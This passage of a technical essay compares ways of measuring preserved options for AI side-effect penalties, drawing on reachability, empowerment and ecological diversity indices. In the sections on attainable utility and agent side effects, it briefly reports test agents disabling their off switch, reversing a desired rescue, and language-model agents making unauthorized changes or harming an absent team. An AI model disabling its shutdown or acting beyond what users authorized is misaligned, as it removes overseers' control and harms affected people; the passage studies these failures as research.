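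The same contrast appears if a town replaces the traveller's bus with a tram. The traveller still has three vehicles, so empowerment is unchanged. If the model contains four states, one for each vehicle, the relative reachability penalty is 1/4. That penalty is sensible if the traveller needed the bus because it stops at the hospital, but if the tram is just as good for them, it penalises a harmless change. Relative reachability counts every replaced state as a loss, however similar its replacement is, though an appendix to the 2018 paper sketches a version that gives credit for reaching similar states.

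Empowerment reflects the amount of damage better than relative reachability does. It falls by 1 bit for each broken vase, so by 100 bits for a hundred, whereas relative reachability gives nearly the same penalty for ten broken vases as for a hundred.

### Equal weights

The equal weights in relative reachability come from the factor 1/|S|. Suppose a traveller can choose among the eight trains with different seat colours, a bus and a bicycle, and the model treats these as ten states. Withdrawing two of the trains gives a deviation of 2/10, and so does withdrawing the bus and the bicycle, which leaves the traveller with only trains.

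Unequal weights, which Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning from human feedback, would change such results. If the first of the two vases in the room is an heirloom, the two states in which it is intact might get a weight of 0.4 each, and the other two 0.1 each. The penalty would then be 0.8 for breaking the heirloom and 0.5 for breaking the other vase, whereas equal weights gave 0.5 for both.

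Krakovna and colleagues also propose using a set of representative states, because the exact measure needs the reachability of every state from every other, which is too much to compute in anything larger than a grid world. An AI could find representatives by, for instance, learning policies that lead to distinct places. The choice of representatives would affect how much each option counts. If eight of ten representatives were trains with different seats, trains would make up 80% of the measure, and the penalty would not protect an option with no representative. Choosing good representatives therefore requires deciding which states are distinct.

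### Reward functions in place of states

With attainable utility, the designer makes that choice by picking the auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability is close to a special case, with one reward function per state that equals 1 in that state and 0 elsewhere. In the room with a hundred vases, a designer could instead use one function per vase, worth 1 if the AI can keep that vase intact and 0 if it can't. Breaking one vase would then change the average by 1/100 and breaking all of them would change it by 1, so the penalty would be proportional to the number of vases broken.

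Turner and colleagues mostly used lists of random functions, each of which assigns every state a random number between 0 and 1. They tested the method in five grid worlds, including versions of Box and Vase. They used thirty functions by default, but in Box as few as five were enough to prevent the side effect. They take this as evidence that the ability to pursue one goal usually rises and falls with the ability to pursue others.

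With random reward functions, which menu offers more still depends on how the states are described. Suppose a traveller will pick the best of N options, each with an independent, uniformly random score between 0 and 1. The best score averages N/(N + 1). This is 0.89 for the eight trains on menu A and 0.75 for the train, bus and bicycle on menu B, so menu A comes out ahead, as it does in a plain count. If the functions score only the kind of vehicle, all eight trains get the same score, so menu A's average falls to 0.50 and menu B's stays at 0.75.

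The other difference from relative reachability is that the method penalizes gains as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this because an AI that disables its off switch keeps many states within reach that it would otherwise lose, and a measure that counts only decreases doesn't penalize that. In their tests, an agent using relative reachability with the inaction baseline failed for this reason in the world with an off switch, and it also put the rescued vase back on the belt. They expect relative reachability to pass all five tests with a stepwise baseline and with gains included.

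Krakovna and colleagues likewise found that, with the inaction baseline, agents penalized only for decreases disabled the switch. They add that penalizing gains can discourage an AI from making desirable changes. An AI that could use a new bus route might be penalized about as much for opening it as for closing an old one. Including gains makes the penalty measure how much the AI's own abilities have changed, rather than how many options have been lost.

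### Possible future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives a reason for caring about reachable states at all, which is that someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. An agent that breaks a vase today can't put flowers in it tomorrow. The agent therefore earns extra reward for its ability to complete an unknown future task. In a world without chance, this reward is proportional to

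Σ F(i) × γ^Nᵢ

Nᵢ is the number of steps the agent would need to reach the goal state of task i, and F(i) is the probability of that task. The paper sets F(i) to 1/|S|, so every state is equally likely to be the next goal. Reversibility is the special case in which the only future task is to restore the starting state. It amounts to the unreachability measure with the starting state as baseline.

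In this basic form, the agent has a reason to take the sushi, since some future tasks might require it. The fix is to imagine a second agent that has done nothing since the start, and to give the reward for a task only once both agents have reached the goal. If the idle agent would need Nᵢ′ steps, the exponent becomes the larger of Nᵢ and Nᵢ′. The agent then gets no credit for preserving options that would have disappeared anyway. In worlds without chance, this produces the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline, and the paper proves that the agent has no reason to interfere.

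The proof does not extend to worlds that involve chance. Suppose a person has a 10% probability of walking in and knocking over a vase. The agent should leave the person alone when this happens and otherwise avoid breaking the vase. To do this, it must know what would have happened on this particular occasion, which is hard to find out except in a simulation.

The researchers tested the idea in Sushi, Box, a room with a vase on the shortest path, and puzzles where the agent collected coins among movable boxes. The reversibility reward prevented the damage to the vase but none of the damage to boxes, because the box tasks require an irreversible step. The exact future-task reward with the idle agent prevented every side effect in the worlds where the researchers could compute it, but the computation ran out of memory on the puzzle with three boxes. A neural network could estimate the reward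 for that puzzle, and the agent using those estimates caused an average of 1.04 side effects per episode, compared with 3 for an agent with no extra reward.

Framing the penalty in terms of future tasks makes the equal weights easier to question. A uniform F implies that the next request is as likely to concern the position of one box as anything else in the world. The paper suggests learning F from human feedback, which is another form of the earlier proposal for state weights.

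### The AI's reach and other people's

In *Be Considerate*, Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) designed an alternative that takes other agents into account. In their main example, two simulated agents must each build a box in a locked factory that has only one key. An agent that leaves with the key could still bring it back, so it may be able to reach the same states as before even though the other agent can no longer do its task.

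The method adds the other agent's reward, multiplied by a coefficient, to the first agent's own. When both agents worked at the same time and the coefficient was 0, the first agent left with the key, scoring −24 while the other scored −123. With any coefficient between 1/90 and 1, the first agent took one extra step to return the key on its way out, which lowered its own score to −25 and raised the other's by 90 points, to −33. With a coefficient above 1, the first agent let the other use the key first, and scored −33 while the other scored −25.

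This protects the right party, but it depends on knowing what other agents might want and what they can do. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues assume that the AI has a probability distribution over other agents' rewards, but do not say where a realistic one would come from.

### Agents that use software

Relative reachability needs a list of states, and an AI agent that works with email, files and databases has no such list. *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites the need to observe states as one reason existing measures are hard to apply to advanced agents. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) adapts attainable utility to a world the AI can only partly observe by comparing the AI's expectations before and after an action. The penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, below deference to humans, keeping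 the off switch working and truthfulness. Nayebi's proofs do not require a specific list of auxiliary rewards, so they leave open which options the penalty would protect.

*Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) observes that researchers working on language-model agents have mostly looked for side effects when evaluating a finished system. Researchers also tend to define side effects without reference to options. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) counts any change the user did not authorize as a side effect. It tested 11 models on 201 office tasks and found such changes in 15.2% of 2,211 runs. This definition includes an unrequested comment on a support ticket, even if it removes no options, but excludes a permanent deletion that the user authorized.

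*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) tested agents that could grant one another favours at the expense of an absent team, and applied an explicit penalty for harm to that team. Among favours designed as traps, the share that caused harm fell from 43.9% to 24.1%. The agents also granted fewer favours, 70.5% instead of 77.5%. The penalty relied on someone having already decided what counted as harm.

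*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents the closest recent work to a reachability penalty, a five-level scale that rates an action by whether the agent, or whoever it acts for, could reverse it with the access they already have. The scale runs from actions that only read data to ones such as sending a message to outsiders, who may read it before anyone can delete it. It measures how recoverable an action is but does not count the options the action removes.

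Their experiments in ordinary software reproduce the problem with using the starting state as the baseline. An agent edited a file, another writer then changed it, and the researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file, which is a perfect recovery when measured against the starting state but erased the other writer's work. The second restored the copy only if nobody had changed the file since. The third preserved the later work by merging the two versions when the changes were in separate paragraphs, and did not merge them when the changes overlapped.

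## Number and evenness

Relative reachability gives every state the same weight, and so does empowerment in a world without chance. Pattanaik and Xu's 1990 theorem is the main formal argument for such plain counting. Many ecologists prefer measures that combine the number of species (richness) with how equally individuals are spread across them (evenness). Anyone who applies these measures to options has to say what an option's weight means.

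### Three conditions that lead to a plain count

Pattanaik and Xu ranked menus by how much freedom of choice they offer. They assumed that the ranking is transitive, so that if one menu offers at least as much as another, and that one at least as much as a third, the first offers at least as much as the third. They added three conditions:

- No choice: all menus with a single item offer the same freedom. A traveller who can only take the train has no choice, and neither has one who can only take the bus.
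- Expansion: a menu of two items offers more freedom than a menu with only one of them.
- Independence: adding the same new item to two menus, or removing the same item from both, does not change how they compare.

The proof first shows that swapping one item for another never changes a menu's rank. Under the no-choice condition, a train alone ranks equal to a bus alone. Under independence, adding a bicycle to both menus keeps them equal, so "train or bicycle" ranks equal to "bus or bicycle", and the same holds for any further items added to both. Since repeated swaps can turn any menu into any other of the same size, all menus of the same size rank equal.

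The rest of the proof compares menus of different sizes. By the expansion condition, "train or bus" ranks above "train". Adding the same items to both menus preserves this ranking, so a new item improves any menu. Menu A, which has eight trains, must then rank above menu B, which has a train, a bus and a bicycle.

Since most travellers would prefer the choice on menu B, at least one condition must be wrong, and independence is the one to doubt. A menu with only a red-seated train ranks equal to a menu with only a bicycle. If both menus gain a train with blue seats, independence requires them to stay equal. But the first menu now offers a choice between two seat colours, while the second offers a choice between a train and a bicycle. How much a new item adds depends on what is already on the menu, and independence rules this out.

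Weakening the expansion condition does not solve the problem. Suppose the blue seats add nothing to a menu that already has the red ones. Because all menus of two items still rank equal, a bicycle would also add nothing to a menu that has a bus, and every menu would rank the same. Keeping only the part of independence about adding items does not help either. This leaves only counts that stop at some maximum, such as one that treats all menus of three or more items alike, and these still ignore what the items are.

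Some economists also reject the no-choice condition, because being confined to a good option seems better than being confined to a bad one. That objection depends on what the person prefers. *Freedom of choice* (Klemisch-Ahlert, 1993) compares plain counting with a ranking based on the range the options cover. Two trains at 8:00 and 18:00 could rank above three trains at 8:00, 8:05 and 8:10 when judged by range.

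Still, the theorem is a good argument for plain counting when all we know about the items is that they are different. An AI is in that position if it has a list of numbered states and doesn't know what they contain or how they are related. The argument weakens once the AI knows that some of the items are alike, for example that eight of them are trains.

### Ecology's dispute over diversity

Tung, Chave and Levin (2026), in *Beyond species-area curves*, compare two communities of nine individuals. The first has eight individuals of one species and one of another, while the second has five and four. Both have a richness of 2, but the second is more even, and many people would call it more diverse.

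Simpson (1949), in *Measurement of Diversity*, introduced an index that registers the difference. It is the probability that two individuals picked at random belong to the same species:

σ = Σ pᵢ²

Here pᵢ is the share of individuals that belong to species i, and a lower σ means more diversity. If the same individual can be picked twice, σ is 65/81 (about 0.80) for the uneven community and 41/81 (about 0.51) for the even one.

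Other ecologists borrowed entropy from information theory. MacArthur used it in 1955 to measure how stable a food web is, and in 1965 he converted it into an equivalent number of equally common species.

By 1971 there were so many indices of species diversity that Hurlbert, in *The Nonconcept of Species Diversity*, proposed giving up the term. Some ecologists used "diversity" to mean richness, and others to mean a mixture of richness and evenness. Hurlbert argued that nobody had an objective way to decide how much each should count in the mixture, or was likely to find one. Two indices could therefore rank the same communities in opposite orders, with no way to say which was right. Hurlbert also complained that no one had explained what a number of bits per individual meant for the plants and animals concerned.

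Hurlbert recommended replacing diversity with quantities that have a direct biological meaning. One was the probability that two individuals who meet belong to different species, which matters to a fox looking for a woodchuck or an insect looking for its host plant. With 2, 10 and 100 equally common species, this probability is 0.50, 0.90 and 0.99, so beyond a moderate number, extra species change it little. Another was the number of species expected in a sample of a given size.

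*Diversity and Evenness* (1973), by the ecologist Hill, brought several of the competing indices into a single family. They all estimate an effective number of species, and differ only in the value of one parameter, q, which sets how much rare species count. The paper did not settle which value of q to use.

### Deriving the Hill numbers

Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, argues that ecologists had confused diversity with indices of it, as if an engineer had used a sphere's radius in place of its volume. A community of eight equally common species has an entropy of 3 bits and one of sixteen has 4 bits, but most biologists would say the second is twice as diverse. Jost therefore defines a community's diversity as the number of equally common species that would give the same value of the index.

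Many common indices depend on the shares only through the sum Σ pᵢ^q, for some order q. If there are D equally common species, each has a share of 1/D, and the sum is

D × (1/D)^q = D^(1−q)

Setting this equal to the sum for the real community and solving for D gives the Hill number of order q:

D = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

At q = 0, each species present adds 1 to the sum, so D is the number of species. At q = 2, D is 1/σ, the inverse of Simpson's index.

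The formula is undefined at q = 1, where the exponent would be 1/0, but D approaches a limit as q approaches 1. The logarithm of D is ln(Σ pᵢ^q)/(1 − q), whose numerator and denominator both approach 0. Dividing the derivative of the numerator by the derivative of the denominator gives −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ in the limit, which is the entropy H in natural units. So the limit of D is e^H, or 2^H if H is in bits.

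As an example, take four options with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01.

- At q = 0, the Hill number is 4.
- At q = 1, the entropy is −0.97 ln 0.97 − 0.03 ln 0.01, or about 0.168, and e^0.168 is about 1.18.
- At q = 2, the squares add up to 0.9409 + 0.0003 = 0.9412, and 1/0.9412 is about 1.06.

The same person thus has four options or barely more than one, depending on q. Van Dam explains the Hill number as the inverse of an average share. At q = 2, the average weights each option's share by that same share. Since the person nearly always takes the option with a share of 0.97, the average and its inverse are both close to 1.

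Hurlbert's expected number of species is a more concrete way to read the same probabilities. If the person chooses ten times, they will use about 1.3 different options on average. If they choose a hundred times, they will use about 2.9. The rare options add little to the count over ten choices but make up most of it over a hundred.

The conversion to effective numbers matters when someone measures a loss. Jost imagines two bird communities, one in Costa Rica and one in Indonesia, each with 50 equally common species and none in common. Each community has half of the 100 species, but its entropy is 85% of the entropy of the two combined, and its value on another common index, 1 − σ, is 99% of the combined value. A side-effect penalty based on entropy could mislead in the same way, because an AI that removed 50 of a person's 100 equally weighted options would lower the entropy by only 15%.

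Jost found a similar discrepancy in data on nearly 12,000 butterflies from the canopy and understorey of a South American rainforest. According to the ratio based on 1 − σ, the average layer contained 95% of the forest's diversity, which suggests the layers are almost the same. But the ratio of effective numbers was 59%, close to the minimum of 50% for two layers with no species in common.

Hill numbers also double if every type splits into two equal halves, whatever the value of q. Jost counts this as an advantage, and it is a natural requirement for species, but it can be a drawback for options. Hill numbers combine number and evenness, but they don't determine what counts as a separate type. Suppose a traveller uses a train, a bus and a bicycle equally often, and each comes in two colours that the traveller also uses equally often. Counting the colours as separate types raises the Hill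 number from 3 to 6.

### Diversity profiles

A diversity profile is a graph of the Hill number against q, starting at the plain number of types. Eguchi (2024), in *Information Geometry for Maximum Diversity Distributions*, proves that for any q the Hill number is largest when all types have equal shares, and that it then equals the plain number. The profile is therefore flat when shares are equal. Tung and colleagues prove that it otherwise falls as q rises. At very large q it approaches the inverse of the largest share, so it depends only on how common the most common type is.

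Two profiles can cross, and different measures then rank the pair in opposite orders. Suppose one person eats half their lunches at one café and divides the rest equally among ten others, while a second person divides their lunches equally among five cafés.

| Order | One café at 50%, ten at 5% | Five cafés at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| q = 0 (plain number) | 11 | 5 |
| q = 1 (from entropy) | 6.3 | 5 |
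| q = 2 (from Simpson's index) | 3.6 | 5 |
| q → ∞ (largest share only) | 2 | 5 |

The first person's lunches are more diverse by entropy but less diverse by Simpson's index, though both measures combine richness with evenness. The profiles cross near q = 1.4. If they did not cross, one person's lunches would be more diverse at every order, and we could compare them without choosing a value of q.

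An ecologist can publish the whole profile, but an AI that maximizes a count needs a single number, so its designer has to choose q. At q = 0, an AI gets full credit for adding an option that the person has a one-in-a-million chance of using, but at q = 2 it gets almost none. Tung and colleagues repeat Hill's warning against "peculiar" orders and advise choosing values of q that have a clear interpretation.

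Jost favours q = 1 because it is the only order that weights species exactly by how common they are. A lower q gives extra influence to rare species, and a higher q gives it to common ones. This is a good reason to choose q = 1 if the shares already measure what matters. For options, it is unclear what the shares are, so a designer needs to settle that before choosing q.

### What the weights could mean

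Equal weights are the simplest choice. Every Hill number then equals the number of options, whatever the value of q. But equal weights ignore how reliable each option is.

Weighting each option by its chance of success if attempted solves only part of this problem, because Hill numbers depend on shares that add up to 1. For example, a storm might cut a traveller's chance of reaching town from nine in ten to one in ten, whether by train, bus or bicycle. Each option's share would still be one third, so the Hill number would still be 3, even though the traveller would probably not reach town. A measure that reflects this loss has to add up the chances of success instead of converting them to shares.

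Empowerment accounts for unreliable options by choosing the action probabilities that carry the most information from actions to results. Suppose a traveller can either stay at home or try for a bus that gets through half the time and otherwise leaves them at home. The most informative policy is to try for the bus with probability 0.4 and stay at home with probability 0.6, which gives 0.32 bits, or 1.25 options. These weights reflect how reliably each action produces a distinct result, so they would be the same whether the bus went to a hospital or a car showroom.

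A prior over goals would address this. It is a probability distribution over what the person might turn out to want, like the distribution over future tasks that Krakovna and colleagues used. The hospital bus's weight would depend on how likely the traveller is to need a hospital. Unlike a record of past trips, the prior can give weight to an option the traveller has never used.

One objection, which also applies to learned state weights, is that someone has to know what people are likely to want. A distribution based on the average person will also give too little weight to the needs of anyone unusual. Probability also leaves out what is at stake. A traveller might need the hospital on one day in a thousand and the cinema on one day in ten, but losing access to the hospital would usually be worse. Including the stakes would turn the weights into judgments of value.

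Predicted choices are easier to obtain because an AI can learn them by observing people. Franzmeyer and colleagues' measures use them, and so does effective empowerment. The objection is that they give little weight to rights that people rarely use. Suppose that in a given month an employee continues in the job with a probability of 0.97, and resigns, takes unpaid leave or makes a formal complaint with a probability of 0.01 each. The employer then removes the right to resign, and the employee continues in the job in the months when they would have resigned. The table shows the effect on the number of options.

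| Order | With the right to resign | Without it | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| q = 0 | 4 | 3 | 25% |
| q = 1 | 1.18 | 1.12 | 5% |
| q = 2 | 1.06 | 1.04 | 2% |

An AI that protected the number of options at q = 2 would have little reason to protect the employee's right to resign. Yet that right may be a large part of why the employer treats the employee well, and better treatment makes the employee less likely to resign. The option's low probability can therefore result from its importance.

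Hurlbert points out that the fungus that causes chestnut blight makes up a tiny part of the life in the forests of the eastern United States but has had a major influence on them. Hurlbert therefore suggests defining a species' importance as the total change in the productivity of all species that removing it would cause. One could similarly define an option's importance as how much the person's life would change without it, but estimating this would require a detailed model of the person and of everyone who responds to them.

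There is still reason to take some account of behaviour. *Nicolas Côté on measuring freedom* (2020) discusses the philosopher Côté's example of two people with identical menus of options. Regina reliably does what she decides to do, while Willy nearly always gives in to temptation and abandons his plans. The two are equally free under any measure based only on the menu.

A measure can distinguish Regina from Willy without discounting options she rarely takes. It would use the probability that each would succeed in leaving if they decided to, rather than the probability that they will leave. Regina may have a 1% chance of resigning this month but a 95% chance of succeeding if she decides to. Heitzig and Potham's model of how people would act if they had a given goal is based on this kind of conditional probability.

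### An assistant that completes the predictable parts

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, by Ellis, Myers and colleagues, applies predicted choices to programming. As a programmer types, an assistant suggests the next piece of code, and the programmer accepts or rejects it. The assistant is meant to supply routine code and stop where the programmer has a real decision to make.

To train the assistant, Ellis and colleagues start with a finished program and pick a random point in it. A language model estimates the probability p of the text that follows, given only the text so far and not the problem that the program solves. The researchers then select the longest continuation for which

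−log₂ p < η

where η is a threshold that they choose. With η = 0.32, the continuation as a whole must have a probability of at least about 80%. With η = 4, it needs only about 6%, which allows longer suggestions. The assistant learns to produce the selected text and then stop. The method needs no ratings from people and no information about what the programmer is trying to do.

The link to empowerment is that the information an action carries about the future can't exceed the uncertainty about the action itself:

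I(action; future) = H(action) − H(action | future) ≤ H(action)

Here the action is the next word, or fragment of a word, that the programmer writes. If it is easy to predict, H(action) is low, so the programmer's effective empowerment at that point must be low too. The assistant can then write it without taking over much of the programmer's influence. But the inequality does not guarantee that hard-to-predict text gives the programmer a lot of influence.

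The method also measures influence over the program's text rather than over what the program does. Choosing a variable's name doesn't change how the program runs, but the method can treat it as an important decision because the name may be hard to predict and recurs throughout the later text.

Ellis and colleagues first tested the method on 554 programming problems, with language models in place of programmers. They compared it with assistants that had no extra training, some of which had capped suggestion lengths, and with assistants trained on continuations of fixed or random length. The table gives the share of problems solved, with η = 0.32 for the new method.

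| Simulated programmer | Assistant | New method | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The new method came first in all six comparisons, but its lead of 21.8% to 19.8% in one of them could be due to chance, since the standard errors were about two percentage points. Short suggestions alone did not explain the results. With the Llama programmer, untrained assistants limited to ten tokens (words or fragments of words) had more of their suggestions accepted than the new method did, but led to fewer correct programs.

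The researchers then ran a double-blind study with 18 people. Each participant worked on one of two Python problems, first alone for 25 minutes and then for 15 minutes with each of two assistants, in random order. Both assistants used Llama 3.1 8B. One used the new method with η = 4, and the other was the untrained model with a limit of 20 tokens per suggestion. The researchers chose these versions because people in a pilot study tended to prefer them.

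| Result | New method | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would most enjoy using it | 78% | 22% |
| Participants who found its suggestions more relevant | 61% | 39% |
| Suggestions per participant | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length of a suggestion | 43.6 characters | 82.2 characters |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

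The differences in enjoyment, acceptance and deletion were statistically significant, but the difference in relevance was not. Of the 18 participants, 17 said they had to delete the new assistant's work less often.

These results show that people preferred an assistant that suggested less and got more of it right. They are weaker evidence that it stopped at the decisions that mattered to the participants. The untrained model's suggestions were more frequent and almost twice as long, so some participants may have preferred fewer interruptions. Comparing the assistant with one that made equally short and infrequent suggestions, but stopped at random points, would separate the two explanations.

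Predicting choices does little harm in this setting, because a programmer who wants something unusual can reject the suggestion and keep typing. Ellis and colleagues propose extending the method to agents that recognize when a person's next action is predictable and take it for them. In the example with probabilities of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01, such an agent would take the most likely action and be right 97% of the time. In the other 3% of cases, it would act before the person could choose one of the rare options, and if the action were irreversible, the person could not recover that option by rejecting the action afterward.

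## Weighting options by how similar they are

A Hill number treats any two options as completely different, regardless of their weights or the value of q. Eight trains that differ only in seat colour therefore score as highly as eight unrelated ways of travelling. Leinster and Cobbold (2012), in *Measuring diversity: the importance of species similarity*, generalized Hill numbers by adding the similarity of each pair of types as an input.

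### From abundance to ordinariness

That input is a similarity matrix Z, a table that gives each pair of types a similarity from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The next step is to calculate what Leinster calls the ordinariness of each type:

(Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ

This is the average similarity between type i and a type drawn at random according to the weights p. A rare species of thorn bush is still ordinary in a landscape full of other thorn bushes. The diversity of order q is then

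D = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q))

The Hill number has the same formula with pᵢ in place of (Zp)ᵢ. At q = 2, D is 1 divided by the average similarity of two random draws.

Suppose any two trains on menu A have a similarity of 0.95, any two vehicles on menu B have a similarity of 0.3, and all options on a menu have equal weight. The ordinariness of each train is (1 + 7 × 0.95)/8, or about 0.96, and that of each vehicle is (1 + 2 × 0.3)/3, or about 0.53. When every option on a menu is equally ordinary, D is the inverse of their shared ordinariness at every order. Menu A therefore has about 1.05 effective options and menu B about 1.88, which is the ranking most travellers would give.

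Leinster proves several properties that help to make sense of such scores:

- Effective number: n equally weighted options with nothing in common score n.
- Identical types: merging two identical options into one, and adding their weights together, leaves the score unchanged.
- Monotonicity: if some pairs become more similar and the weights stay the same, the score can't rise.

Needless subdivision also inflates this measure less. Splitting a train, a bus and a bicycle into two colours each doubled the Hill number from 3 to 6. If different vehicles have a similarity of 0 and two colours of the same vehicle have a similarity of 0.95, the new score rises only from 3 to 3.08.

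The order-2 version is closely related to an older index, Rao's quadratic entropy, which is the average dissimilarity of two random draws:

Q = 1 − Σ pᵢ Zᵢⱼ pⱼ, so D = 1/(1 − Q)

Q is 0.04 for menu A and 0.47 for menu B. It always ranks menus in the same order as D, but it is not a number of options. When the options have nothing in common, Q is the probability that Hurlbert recommended.

Leinster points out that one can estimate the order-2 score without sorting anything into types, by drawing random pairs, averaging their similarities and taking the reciprocal of the average. This is useful for studying microbes, and a program could apply the same method to pairs of simulated futures.

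Taking similarity into account can reverse which of two communities ranks as more diverse. Leinster gives counts of six butterfly species in the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If the species are treated as having nothing in common, the order-2 diversity is 3.7 in the canopy and 3.2 in the understorey. If species of the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the figures become 2.4 and 2.8. The ranking reverses because a single genus accounts for 72% of the butterflies in the canopy but only 41% in the understorey.

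### A second train

With equal weights, adding a duplicate option can lower the score. Suppose a traveller can take a train or a bus, which have nothing in common, so the score is 2. The railway then adds a second train, identical to the first. Each option now has a weight of 1/3. Each train has an ordinariness of 2/3 and the bus has an ordinariness of 1/3, so the average is 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9, and the order-2 score falls to 1.8. An AI that maximized this score would have a reason to cancel the second train.

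The identical-types property does not prevent this. It would let us merge the two trains into one with a weight of 2/3, but equal weighting gives a single train only 1/2.

Leinster defends a similar result in ecology. If a forest has one species of oak and ten of pine, all equally common, adding an eleventh equally common pine species makes pine even more dominant, so it is reasonable for diversity to fall. That defence depends on relative abundance, so it does not carry over to travel options, where adding a second train does not make the bus any scarcer.

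Duplicates can also raise the score. *Measuring Diversity* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) gives an example with three objects on a circle, where the middle one is closer to one neighbour than to the other. Replacing the middle object with a copy of its nearer neighbour raises a score equivalent to the order-2 measure from 1.76 to 1.79, even though only two distinct objects remain.

One remedy is to use whichever weights give the highest score, which Leinster calls the maximum diversity, instead of fixing the weights in advance. In *Maximizing diversity in biology and beyond*, Leinster and Meckes (2015) prove that at least one set of weights maximizes the score for every q, and that this maximum is the same for every q. The designer therefore doesn't have to choose the weights or the order q. Empowerment involves a similar maximization over action probabilities.

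Adding an option never lowers the maximum, because the calculation can give the new option a weight of 0, which has the same effect as leaving it out. In the example with two identical trains and a bus, the best weights give half to the bus and split the other half between the trains in any way, so the score stays at 2.

To find the maximum diversity, one solves Zw = 1 for each subset of the options, which means finding numbers w such that Σⱼ Zᵢⱼ wⱼ = 1 for every option i in the subset. If none of the numbers is negative, their sum is a candidate, and the largest candidate is the maximum diversity. Leinster and Meckes illustrate this with two similar species of frog and one of newt. With the similarities Leinster uses for that example, two trains would have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.4 to a bus. The solution for all three options is w = 0.38 for each train and 0.70 for the bus,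 and the three numbers add up to 1.46. Dividing by this sum gives weights of 0.26 for each train and 0.48 for the bus.

With only one of the trains, the maximum is 2/1.4, or 1.43, so adding the second train raises the score slightly, to 1.46. With equal weights, adding the second train would have lowered the score to 1.41.

Maximum diversity has drawbacks of its own:

- It can ignore an option that is not a duplicate. If a tram has a similarity of 0.5 to both a train and a bus, and the train and the bus have nothing in common, the best weight for the tram is 0. An AI could then remove the tram without lowering the score.
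- Its weights can't reflect how reliable an option is or how much it matters, because the calculation has already used them to maximize the score.
- The theorem requires similarity to be symmetric, whereas substitution often works in one direction only. A ticket valid on any train can replace a ticket for the 8:00, but not the other way round. Leinster shows that without symmetry the maximum can again depend on q.
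- The number of subsets doubles with each extra option. Leinster and Meckes report that an ordinary laptop handled 25 types in a few seconds, but they expect no fast method to work for every large matrix. Similarities that come from a tree, such as a classification into species and genera, are much easier.

Mironov and Prokhorenkova looked for a score that avoids such problems when the number of objects is fixed. They required it to rise when the distance between any two objects grows, fall when a duplicate replaces a distinct object, and change continuously. None of the 14 existing measures they examined meets all three conditions. They constructed two that do, but both are too slow to compute for large collections.

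### Reaching something similar

The side-effect penalty of Krakovna and colleagues has a version that uses similarity in much the same way. Instead of asking whether the AI can reach state x exactly, this version measures how close it can get:

R(s; x) = max lim E[e^(−δ(sₜ, x))]

Here δ is the distance between x and the AI's state sₜ after t steps, the limit is taken as t goes to infinity, and the maximum is over the AI's policies. Ecologists often turn distances into similarities with the same formula, Z = e^(−d). If all different states are infinitely far apart, this version reduces to plain reachability, just as the similarity-sensitive measure reduces to a Hill number when different types have zero similarity.

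This version resolves the case of the town that replaced its bus with a tram, which relative reachability penalized by 1/4. If the bus and tram have a similarity of 0.9, the reachability of the bus state falls only from 1 to 0.9, and the penalty is 0.1/4, or 0.025. If the bus stops at a hospital and the tram does not, a designer who knew this could set their similarity to 0.3, and the penalty would be 0.7/4, or 0.175.

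Weighting by similarity also helps with the ten-state model, in which withdrawing two of the eight trains counted as the same loss as withdrawing the bus and the bicycle. With the similarities used for menus A and B, the loss is 2 × 0.05/10, or 0.01, for the two trains and 2 × 0.7/10, or 0.14, for the bus and the bicycle.

But the penalty is still an average over states, so types of transport with many near-identical states keep their extra influence. The penalty is 0.56 for withdrawing all eight trains and 0.07 for withdrawing only the bus. The railway counts eight times as much as the bus only because the model has a separate state for each of eight seat colours. Krakovna and colleagues defined this version mathematically but did not include it in their experiments.

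### The Vendi score

Researchers in machine learning need to measure diversity too, for example to check whether a model that generates images keeps producing the same few. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, adapted the ecologists' approach for this purpose. Their method divides the similarity matrix of n samples by n and finds its eigenvalues, which are numbers that describe how much of the variation lies along each independent direction. For a suitable matrix these numbers are never negative and add up to 1, so they have an entropy, and the Vendi score is e raised to that entropy:

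V = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

For menu B, the eigenvalues are 0.533, 0.233 and 0.233, for a score of 2.76. For menu A, one eigenvalue is 0.956 and the other seven are 0.006 each, for a score of 1.30. The score is 1 for n identical samples and n for n samples with nothing in common.

Friedman and Dieng argue that their Vendi score detects correlations between features that Leinster and Cobbold's measure misses. Suppose one timetable offers a morning train, an evening train, a morning bus and an evening bus, and another offers two morning trains and two evening buses. Two journeys have a similarity of 1 if they share both vehicle and time, 0.5 if they share only one, and 0 if they share neither. On either timetable, the average similarity between a journey and one picked at random is 0.5, so Leinster and Cobbold's measure gives both a score of 2. The Vendi score is 2.83 for the first timetable and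 2 for the second. This difference matters for a measure of freedom because only the first timetable lets the traveller choose the vehicle and the time separately.

The Vendi score can still fall when a duplicate is added. An identical second train, for example, lowers it from 2 to 1.89. Mironov and Prokhorenkova found that it can also fall when one object moves away from all the others, in their example from 1.941 to 1.916.

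### Groups, distances and attributes

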